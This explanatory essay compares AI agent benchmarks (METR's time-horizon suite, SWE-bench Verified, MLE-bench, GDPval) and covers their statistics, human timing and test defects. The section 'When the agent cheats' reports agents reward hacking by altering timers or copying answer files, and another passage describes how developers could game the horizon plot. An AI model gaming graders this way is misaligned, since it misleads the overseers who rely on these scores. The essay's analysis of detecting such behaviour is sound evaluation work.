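# Benchmarks of autonomous AI task ability: what METR's task suite, SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and GDPval measure and how sharply they discriminate

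## What the four benchmarks are and the two curves that describe them

A benchmark of autonomous task ability measures how much work an AI system can do on its own. It has a fixed set of tasks and a rule for judging the results. Earlier tests of language models mostly consisted of questions with graded answers. In these benchmarks, the system must complete a whole job, such as fixing a bug in a program or drafting a document that a client could use. It works in many steps, looking at the result of each before taking the next.

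Four such benchmarks are in wide use. METR, a research non-profit, runs a suite of software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) based the "time horizon" on this suite, which expresses what a system can do as a length of human working time. The other three benchmarks come from OpenAI. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presented a set of real faults in open-source code for the system to repair, though OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) turned past machine-learning competitions into tasks, and *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) collected assignments from professionals in 44 occupations.

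### One task and its parts

Kwa and colleagues call one family of METR's tasks munge_data. The task is to write a Python script that converts data files from one format into another, working out the unstated conversion rules from example files. METR gives 56 minutes as the time a skilled person needs.

A language model only produces text, so to do this job it needs software that passes it the instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and stops it when it has used up its allowance of time or text. This software is called a scaffold, or sometimes a harness, and an agent is a model running in a loop inside one. On munge_data, an agent might open two example files, guess a rule, write a script, run it, find a field in the wrong place and try again. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, points out that testing an agent means testing the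 model and the scaffold together. The scaffold can matter a great deal. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a related but easier benchmark than SWE-bench Verified, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a better one.

The grader is the procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For METR's tasks, it is a program. If the program gives a score on a sliding scale, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance, so every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Other benchmarks use human experts or a second model as graders. According to Anthropic, code graders are fast, cheap and reproducible but can reject valid answers in an unexpected form, while experts give the most trusted judgements but are the most expensive. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so METR runs each agent six times on each task. If four of the six runs succeed,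 the agent's success rate on that task is 67%.

Human time is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the task, generally with the same instructions as the agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two people need 30 minutes and 2 hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes (the ordinary average would be 75). Human time does not depend on the agent's speed, so munge_data is a 56-minute task even if an agent finishes it in five minutes.

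The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's professionals start without context, much as a new hire would. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an experienced engineer who already knows the codebase. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with regular maintainers on repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. An hour of human time on one benchmark may therefore represent much more or less work than an hour on another.

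### The four benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Source of human times | Grader | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite (version 1.1) | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity | 228 | Timed attempts by professionals; expert estimates for the rest | Automatic scoring program | 50% time horizon, in minutes or hours of human time |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to open-source Python code | 500 | Developers' estimates, in bands from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours | Tests hidden from the agent | Share of faults repaired |
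| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions from the Kaggle website | 75 | The benchmark authors' estimates, in three bands, without the time a computer spends training models | Medal thresholds from the human leaderboard | Share of attempts that win any medal |
| GDPval | Documents and other deliverables from 44 occupations | 1,320, of which 220 are public | Experts' estimates | Blind comparison by experts with a professional's work | Win rate, here with ties counted for the model |

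The suite METR released in January 2026, version 1.1, has 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of these tasks rely on estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

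Equal percentages in the last column do not mean equal achievements. A score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified means that half the repairs passed their tests. On MLE-bench, it means that half the attempts would have earned at least a bronze medal against human competitors, a much more selective standard. On GDPval, it means that experts judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's in half the comparisons.

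### The success curve

An agent will usually succeed on most of the tasks in a benchmark that take people a short time and fail on most of those that take people a long time. The agent's success curve plots its probability of success against human time. Nguyen and Fithian define the height of the curve at time t as the agent's average chance of success over all tasks that take people that long.

A straight line describes such a curve badly, since a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. Statisticians get round this with odds. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and they can take any value. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, log-odds of 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%; on the other side, −1 corresponds to 27% and −2 to 12%. The logistic function turns log-odds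 x back into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

METR's method assumes that an agent's log-odds of success fall in a straight line as human time doubles and doubles again. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian:

log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(t)

Here α is the agent's log-odds of success on a task that takes a human one unit of time (one minute, say), and β is the slope, the amount the log-odds fall with each doubling of human time. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are zero, so log₂(t) = α/β.

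The slope matters as much as the horizon, because two agents with the same horizon can perform quite differently. Suppose two agents both have a 50% horizon of one hour, the first with a slope of 1 and the second with a slope of 0.5. On 15-minute tasks, the first succeeds 88% of the time and the second 73%. On four-hour tasks, the second does better, succeeding 27% of the time compared with 12% for the first. The first agent is at least 80% reliable on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, but the second only on tasks of up to just under 9 minutes.

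A success curve is also an average over different tasks, so a height of 50% at one hour could mean that the agent has an even chance on every one-hour task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR places its own results somewhere in between.

The detail in the curve depends on the human times available for each benchmark. METR has a separate time for each task, ranging from seconds to many hours. SWE-bench Verified groups its times into four bands, which allow four points on the curve, and MLE-bench's three bands allow three. For GDPval, an analyst would first have to define success, for instance as a win or a tie against the professional.

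### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Human time is only a stand-in for how hard a task is for an AI system. Item response theory, a body of statistics that comes from human testing, does without it and estimates difficulty from the results themselves. Its two-parameter formula gives the probability that a certain model succeeds on a certain task:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This is the logistic function again, with a(θ − b) as the log-odds of success. The model's ability is θ, and a higher value means a better chance on every task. The task's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The task's discrimination, a, is the gain in log-odds for each unit of ability, so it determines how steeply the chance of success rises as models improve.

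Suppose one model's ability is half a unit below a task's difficulty and another's is half a unit above. If a is 2, they succeed 27% and 73% of the time, and a handful of runs will probably show which is better. If a is 0.5, they succeed 44% and 56% of the time, and ranking them confidently would take a great many runs.

A statistician estimates these numbers from a table of which models succeeded and failed at which tasks, by finding the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that would make those results most likely. A task's failure rate alone is not an adequate measure of its difficulty, because it also matters how capable the models that failed were, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They use a one-parameter version of the formula, in which every task has the same discrimination.

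The resulting scale has no natural unit, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. Kwa and colleagues avoid this problem by using human time in place of estimated difficulty, so their results are in minutes and hours. Their regression also differs from the two-parameter formula by giving each agent its own slope, instead of giving each task its own discrimination, a.

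### The score curve

The second curve, called the score curve, describes a benchmark. It plots models' overall scores on the same set of tasks against their ability. Because the overall score is an average of success rates over the tasks, the curve depends on how the tasks are distributed in difficulty. Sun and colleagues show that if a benchmark has no tasks in some range of difficulty, a model can improve a lot within that range while its score barely moves.

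A benchmark can be steep on one curve and flat on the other. Two hypothetical benchmarks, Ladder and Block, each have eleven tasks. The time a person needs doubles from one task to the next, from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes, and every task has a discrimination of 2. On Ladder, difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling, from 0 to 10. On Block, every task has a difficulty of 5, because the longer tasks take people more work but are no harder for the models. Two models, one of ability 5 and the other of ability 6, take both benchmarks.

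| Human time | Ladder, ability 5 | Ladder, ability 6 | Block, ability 5 | Block, ability 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 98% | over 99% | 50% | 88% |
| 16 minutes | 88% | 98% | 50% | 88% |
| 32 minutes | 50% | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 12% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 128 minutes | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Score on all eleven tasks | 50% | 59% | 50% | 88% |

Reading down a column gives a success curve, which falls by 2 log-odds per doubling on Ladder and is flat on Block. The bottom row gives two points on each score curve, and here Block's curve is the steeper one. One more unit of ability adds 38 points on Block and 9 on Ladder. Block gains more because the extra ability helps with all its tasks, while on Ladder it in effect brings only one more task out of eleven within reach.

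Writers use "discrimination" loosely for both kinds of steepness because, in the item response formula, the number a multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. It therefore determines how fast success rises with ability and, equally, how fast it falls with difficulty. But the success curve is plotted against human time, which may follow difficulty closely, as on Ladder, or not at all, as on Block. It is safer to use "slope" for the success curve, in log-odds per doubling of human time, and "discrimination" for how strongly a task or a benchmark separates models of different ability.

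Discrimination in that sense depends on which models are compared, so the group must always be stated. Two much stronger models, of ability 9 and 10, would both succeed on Block more than 99.9% of the time, and no practical number of runs would tell them apart. This is called saturation. The best models score so close to the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates them, even though its tasks are unchanged and each still has a discrimination of 2. On Ladder, the two models would score 86% and 94%.

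## METR's task suite and the time horizon

Kwa and colleagues wanted to measure both GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the agents of 2025 on one scale. Most benchmarks saturate too quickly for that. GPT-2 would have scored zero on a test hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, and Claude would have had a perfect score on any test GPT-2 could manage. The researchers therefore combined tasks that take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours, and they report each agent's result as a point in that range. The accuracy of these results depends on how well METR knows the human times and how many tasks lie near the point where a given agent starts to fail.

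### Three sources of tasks

The shortest tasks are the Software Atomic Actions, or SWAA, a set of 66 single steps from a developer's day that take between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, find_shell_script, the agent sees four file names (run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md) and has to pick the shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. METR wrote these tasks so that it could measure models released before 2023 on the same scale.

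HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, covers most of the range of task lengths above one minute. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, the longest of which takes 30 hours. Tasks in this range include munge_data, a file-conversion task, and oxdna_simple, a nine-minute task in which the agent must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Kwa and colleagues estimate that a task has to last about an hour before it could be a paid project in its own right.

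RE-Bench supplies seven problems in machine-learning research engineering, each eight hours long. In one, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing what it does. Such a task has no natural pass mark, so METR uses the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours. HCAST tasks that are scored on a scale have a target score, which METR also gives to the people it times.

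METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Many of the 228 tasks are closely related. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families, which range from one to 20 tasks each according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The family wikipedia_research, for example, consists of simple factual questions that a person can look up in about a minute. An agent that can answer one of them can probably answer the others, so twenty such tasks provide much less information about its ability than twenty unrelated ones would.

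### Timing people

METR calls the professionals who attempt its tasks "baseliners". They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average, and most of them went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They made more than 800 attempts at tasks for the original suite, which took 2,529 hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task in the current suite typically has about four attempts.

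In the original data, baseliners succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks but in only 286 of 558 at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times from the successful ones. People's times on the same task vary a lot, so the ordinary average would be higher, by about 25% per task according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026).

Discarding the failures is harder to defend. Suppose four people attempt a task, two finish in 2 and 3 hours, and the other two give up after 6. The geometric mean of the successes is just under two and a half hours, yet half the group needed more than six. Survival analysis, the standard statistical remedy, would treat each abandoned attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it. METR accepts that this would lengthen its human times, but says it leaves failed attempts out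 because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. An attempt that ends because of a broken connection, for example, isn't evidence that the task is long.

METR uses experts' estimates of task length where it lacks human timings, most commonly for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that last eight hours or more, METR has human timings for only five. The task lengths that matter most for the newest models are therefore based largely on expert judgement.

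A time horizon of two hours means two hours for the kind of person METR hired as a baseliner, and it is unclear whether these are the right people to use. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin complains that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. If those peers are quicker than ordinary engineers, the recorded times are too short and so are the horizons. METR expects the opposite error, because its baseliners lack the context that a professional has in a familiar job. Both effects may well be present, and nobody has measured how far they cancel out.

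### From runs to a horizon

When METR tests a new model, it first tries it on a small set of development tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the agent six times on each test task. The 2025 paper used eight runs per task.

Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic regression of success on human time, which finds the horizon and slope that best account for the pattern of passes and failures. To stop large task families from dominating the fit, they divide each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 20 tasks then counts about four and a half times as much as a task with no relatives. It would count 20 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and the same if all families did. The square root is a compromise, based on the view that a second similar task adds some information but less than the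 first.

The fitted curve gives an 80% horizon as well as the 50% one. In the original data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the gap can be much wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model, which METR first measured on the original suite, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. This nearly elevenfold gap implies a slope of only about 0.4 log-odds per doubling. By its 80% horizon, the model was no better than some older ones.

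METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If one task in a hundred has a broken grader, even a perfect agent will only just reach 99%. This limits the horizon's use as a guide to delegation, since METR says some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

METR estimates that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore not have changed the outcome on most of these tasks. Much of what makes a task hard for GPT-5 is not reflected in how long the task takes people.

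The original fit also assumes a smooth curve, but success drops abruptly between the SWAA tasks, which all take humans under a minute, and the HCAST tasks, which start at one minute. Nguyen and Fithian later found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. On their reading, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

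### The growth of the horizon

Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025. Between those two models, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate changed the level of the trend but barely changed its pace.

To see how much of this trend might be luck, METR used a bootstrap, which simulates new samples by redrawing from the original one. METR picked task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and recalculated the trend. Over 10,000 repetitions, 95% of the doubling times were between 166 and 240 days.

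The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. If the suite's two-hour tasks are unusually easy, every model that reaches them will have an inflated horizon, but the ratio between one model's horizon and the next will change much less. METR's staff therefore tend to defend the trend while warning against relying on any one model's horizon.

The researchers examined transcripts of failed runs and found that the way agents fail had changed. Of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from late 2023, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, had this cause, while 16 came from giving up too early. The comparison is rough because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but an agent that notices its mistakes and tries something else has an advantage on tasks with many steps.

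The time horizon has doubled faster with later models. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 143 days using only models from 2024, and by 2026 the usual estimate was about four months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the version 1.1 results with a Bayesian version of item response theory. All four fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts diverged sharply. According to the same analysis, METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. An exponential curve summarizes growth since 2019 well, but the data give little reason to prefer it to other curves for forecasting.

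### What errors in the human times do

METR's regression treats each human time as exact, even when it comes from two people or an expert's guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined in November how including the uncertainty in these times affects the result.

The doubling time hardly moved. In every variation of the analysis it changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less stable:

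| Change to the human times | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in each time | Confidence intervals of the horizons widen by 14% |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Shift all times by an amount equal to the spread between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3, up or down |

If every recorded time is half what it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the proportional error varies with task length. Failed attempts could have caused such an error, since people fail more often on long tasks, but in this analysis they had little effect on the doubling time.

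Accounting for the failed attempts that METR discards would raise the time horizon by 28–47%, so a horizon of 5 hours would become 6.4 to 7.4 hours. If horizons double every four months, that increase equals six to ten weeks of progress, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. If an abandoned attempt shows that a task is long, discarding these attempts makes agents look somewhat less capable than they are.

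METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, the baseline times for harder tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and the horizons of recent models would be too low relative to those of older ones. Real growth would then be faster than the plot shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

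### The tasks between one and four hours

During 2025, the time horizons of the leading models moved through the range from one to four hours, but only 14 tasks in the original suite had human times in that range. Shashwat Goel criticized METR's time-horizon plot on this basis, and The Decoder directed readers to his analysis when it reported the result for Claude Opus 4.5.

Some parts of Goel's argument are stronger than others. The first is that the horizon estimates are noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The fitted curve was so low because the model failed all the tasks lasting two to four hours, of which there were only six. Most of these were cybersecurity contests, and Goel suspected that Anthropic had been wary of training its model in a skill that attackers could use. If he is right, Anthropic's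 caution about cybersecurity lowered what looks like a general measure of ability.

He also showed how a developer could game the plot. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and those of the relevant length are mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. A company could buy or generate similar practice material and train on it, which would lengthen its model's time horizon without improving the model as much on other tasks. He didn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. Developers have commercial reasons to make their models good at these subjects, and training for those reasons would have the same effect on the plot.

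Fourteen tasks cover the two doublings from one hour to four, or about seven per doubling, so each additional task an agent solves should lengthen its horizon by roughly 10%, if family weights are ignored. One or two lucky successes would therefore add 10–20%. To go from one hour to four through these tasks alone, an agent would have to solve nearly all of them, which could conceivably result from training aimed at two subjects but not from luck.

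Goel's last point was that the regression method produces the exponential trend almost automatically. He took each model's overall success rate on the suite, ignored which tasks it had passed, assumed the same slope for all models and still recovered the trend. The invented benchmark Ladder shows why this works. Its eleven tasks double in length from one to the next, so each additional success doubles the horizon, whichever task it is. On a suite whose tasks are spread evenly over the doublings in length, the horizon is in effect the overall score expressed in units of time.

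A METR staff member, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that the logistic curve isn't responsible for the trend, since many other curves fit the results reasonably well and lead to the same exponential growth. That seems right, and it is compatible with what Goel found. If the horizon is a conversion of the overall score, almost any sensible curve will convert it in much the same way. But the conversion doesn't determine how fast scores rise from one model to the next, so if progress had slowed in 2025, the same regression would have shown it.

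METR has never really disputed that its suite has few tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) raised doubts about the suite in May 2025, and Thomas Kwa replied in the comments that a time horizon is easy to interpret but makes poor use of data. He explained that METR had written only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create and it had already spent over $150,000. Kwa conceded the critics' point about individual models and relied instead on the long-term trend, which rests on all the tasks and six years of models and could not have been produced by any small group of tasks.

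### Why 16 hours is the limit

The problem Goel found with tasks of one to four hours soon appeared with longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. By then, even the enlarged suite was close to saturation.

That same month METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To locate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and too few unsolved tasks remained to show where its ability ended. Lee points out that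 nobody could therefore say whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real.

The time horizon estimate quickly becomes unreliable once it exceeds the length of the tasks in the suite. If an agent succeeds on 75% of eight-hour tasks and the suite has almost nothing longer, the analyst has to extend the fitted curve beyond the data until it falls to 50%. With a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length, the horizon is about 28 hours, and with a slope of 0.4 it is about 54 hours. If the true success rate is 80%, the second figure becomes 88 hours. A couple of tasks could easily cause this difference of five percentage points, which adds more than a day to the horizon.

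On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon plot and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. This limit comes from the tasks, since agents with true horizons of 40 and 100 hours would both pass nearly all of them.

### When the agent cheats

An automatic grader can only check what its author thought to check. An agent asked to speed up a program might alter the timer, or find the file of expected answers and copy them. Getting the score without doing the task is called reward hacking. METR looks for it by searching the transcripts for keywords and having both language models and people read them. Several reviewers then examine the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the score.

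It is not obvious how to rescore a run in which the agent cheated. If it counts as a failure, the agent gets no credit for a task it could perhaps have done honestly. If it counts as a success, the horizon measures skill at deceiving graders as well as skill at software. Dropping the run can also bias the horizon, because if agents cheat mostly on tasks that are too hard for them, their likeliest failures disappear from the data. Counting cheating runs as failures must give the shortest horizon of the three, and counting them as successes the longest.

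For most of the earlier models, the choice made little difference to what the plot showed. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR evaluated in June 2026, the same runs gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

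The range is so wide because cheating and the shortage of long tasks amplify each other's effects. When an agent passes nearly all the longest tasks, the curve has to be extended a long way to reach 50%, and each disputed run changes both its height and its slope. The same number of disputed runs on ten-minute tasks would barely have changed the estimate for an agent of this ability. Only the 11.3-hour estimate, which comes from treating cheating strictly, lies below METR's 16-hour limit. It can serve as a cautious estimate of what the model does without cheating. The other two mainly show that the suite had too few long tasks to measure the model.

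### The update of November 2026

METR responded with a new suite, TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues presented on 20 November 2026. Its tasks are much longer, which should restore the missing upper end of the scale. The update also includes a capability index, separate from the time horizon, and several tests of judgement. Models did much worse on the judgement tests than on code.

Timing people on the longer tasks is again difficult, and Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes the task lengths as estimates. Version 1.1 already relied on estimates for 26 of its 31 longest tasks, and a suite with much longer tasks will rely on them more. If an expert's estimates for every long task are wrong by a factor of two, the horizons of all the strongest models will shift together. If experts underestimate long tasks more than short ones, progress will also look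 slower than it is.

The reported doubling time with the new suite is 3.6 months, compared with about four months on the old plot. Over a year, the horizon would grow tenfold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. This difference is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because it is only about 10%, four months is itself a rounded figure, and ErnestScribbler got shifts of up to nearly that size just by treating the human times differently. The finding that the old pace roughly held after METR changed the tasks is stronger. If the old plot's slope had depended on the 14 tasks between one and four hours, there would have been no particular reason to expect the same slope with the new suite.

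## SWE-bench Verified: repairing real code against hidden tests

METR kept its suite small because good tasks are expensive to create. SWE-bench Verified avoids most of that expense by reusing work that programmers have already done. Most of its tasks involve fixing bugs that users reported in popular open-source Python projects, and solutions are graded with the tests that contributors wrote when they fixed those bugs. But contributors wrote those tests to check one particular fix, and in 2026 OpenAI concluded that many of the tests fail other fixes that are just as correct.

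### One repair, from report to verdict

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function called kernS that turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that kernS crashed on 2x/(x − 1) because it tried to use a variable before giving it a value. On GitHub, the website where such projects keep their code, a report like this is called an issue. To fix the fault, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the code.

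An agent attempting this task receives the issue text and a snapshot of SymPy's code from before the repair. It can run the user's example to reproduce the crash, but it has to find the cause in a large body of code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that projects in the original, larger version of the benchmark average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, while the average human repair changes 33 lines. The agent submits a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add.

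The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human repair is in place. For the kernS task, the new test checks that the function returns the right expression for the fraction in the user's report. The pass-to-pass tests check that the patch hasn't broken behaviour that already worked. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

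Jimenez and colleagues describe how their own model, SWE-Llama, narrowly failed a task from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. A user had reported that Sphinx formatted one heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. One of the hidden tests generated documentation with the setting off, so the patch rightly failed.

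### From 90,000 pull requests to 500 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each project's tests before and after applying the human-written fix, and dropped every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing or the software didn't install properly. This left 2,294 tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

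The process needed very little human labour, and nobody checked whether the issue contained enough information to pass the tests. In an example OpenAI gives from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user reported that the library ignored one of a function's settings. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and their test requires a warning with the exact wording they agreed on in the pull request discussion. An agent that sees only the issue has almost no chance of producing that wording.

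To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers who knew Python to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original set. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either. The reviewers found unclear issues in 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%. These and other defects eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI kept 500 of the remaining 540 or so, taking as many of the longest tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

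GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with the best open-source scaffold. A larger share of short tasks may explain part of the rise. But the scores of the scaffolds OpenAI tested also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, as expected if the review had mainly removed impossible tasks.

However, the review removed long tasks at a higher rate than short ones. Based on the shares in *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which covers a related benchmark with images, about 377 of the 1,699 tasks were estimated to take more than an hour, and only 45 of these reached SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers therefore rejected about 88% of the long tasks, compared with about 63% of the shorter ones. A long repair involves more decisions, so its issue is presumably more likely to leave one unspecified.

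The remaining tasks cover a narrow part of software engineering. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and that five projects supply over 80%. They cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and only 9% as feature requests.

### The time labels

The time labels are estimates by the developers who reviewed the tasks, and no engineer was timed doing the work. The developers were asked to estimate how long an engineer who already knows the codebase would need to decide on a solution and write it, assuming the task had no defects.

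| Time label | Tasks | Share of the 500 | Average lines changed by the human repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | under 1% | not given |

The first count is OpenAI's, and the others follow from its total of 45 tasks over an hour and Brand and Denain's count of three over four hours. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a similar benchmark for other programming languages, gives 194 and 261 for the first two bands. In both sets of counts, 455 of the 500 tasks, or 91%, have estimates of under an hour. An agent could score 91% by solving only these tasks, so even a very high score is little evidence about work that takes half a day.

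The labels follow the size of the repair, as the last column shows, but the times they give may be far too short. Kwa and colleagues had engineers carry out six of the repairs. The four labelled "under 15 minutes" took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two labelled one to four hours each took between two and three hours.

The four short tasks took a geometric mean of 33 minutes. Kwa and colleagues count each task in that band as 3.9 minutes, about an eighth as long, when they calculate a time horizon from SWE-bench Verified. Six tasks are too few to correct the labels with, and Brand and Denain note that nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the projects. If the engineers were newcomers, the gap is about as large as expected, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to repair METR's own software. The labels could then be accurate for maintainers but far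 too low for newcomers.

### The audit of February 2026

Progress on the benchmark slowed in late 2025, when the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models. It ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

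The engineers found serious defects in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests are too narrow because they require details of one particular solution. For example, one task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, take account of type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import get_annotation, a function that the human programmer created for this purpose and that the issue never mentions. A working solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs.

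In another 26 tasks, the tests check behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. One SymPy pull request fixed three faults in the same function, but the task includes the report of only one. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks have other defects.

Three reviewers had passed every one of these 82 tasks in 2024. They may have missed defects that are easier to see once capable models keep failing a task, or the engineers in 2026 may have applied a stricter standard. Brand and Denain found fewer defects in mid-2025. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. From this they estimated that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was defective, and described their criteria as deliberately strict.

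Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still mentions this estimate, but the page now carries the label "Flawed".

### From 138 tasks to all 500

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. Tests that reject correct solutions are one of the main reasons a capable model would fail, so they are bound to be more common among these tasks than among the 362 that o3 solved reliably. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* applied the figure to the whole benchmark, which would mean nearly 300 defective tasks, but the audit doesn't support that.

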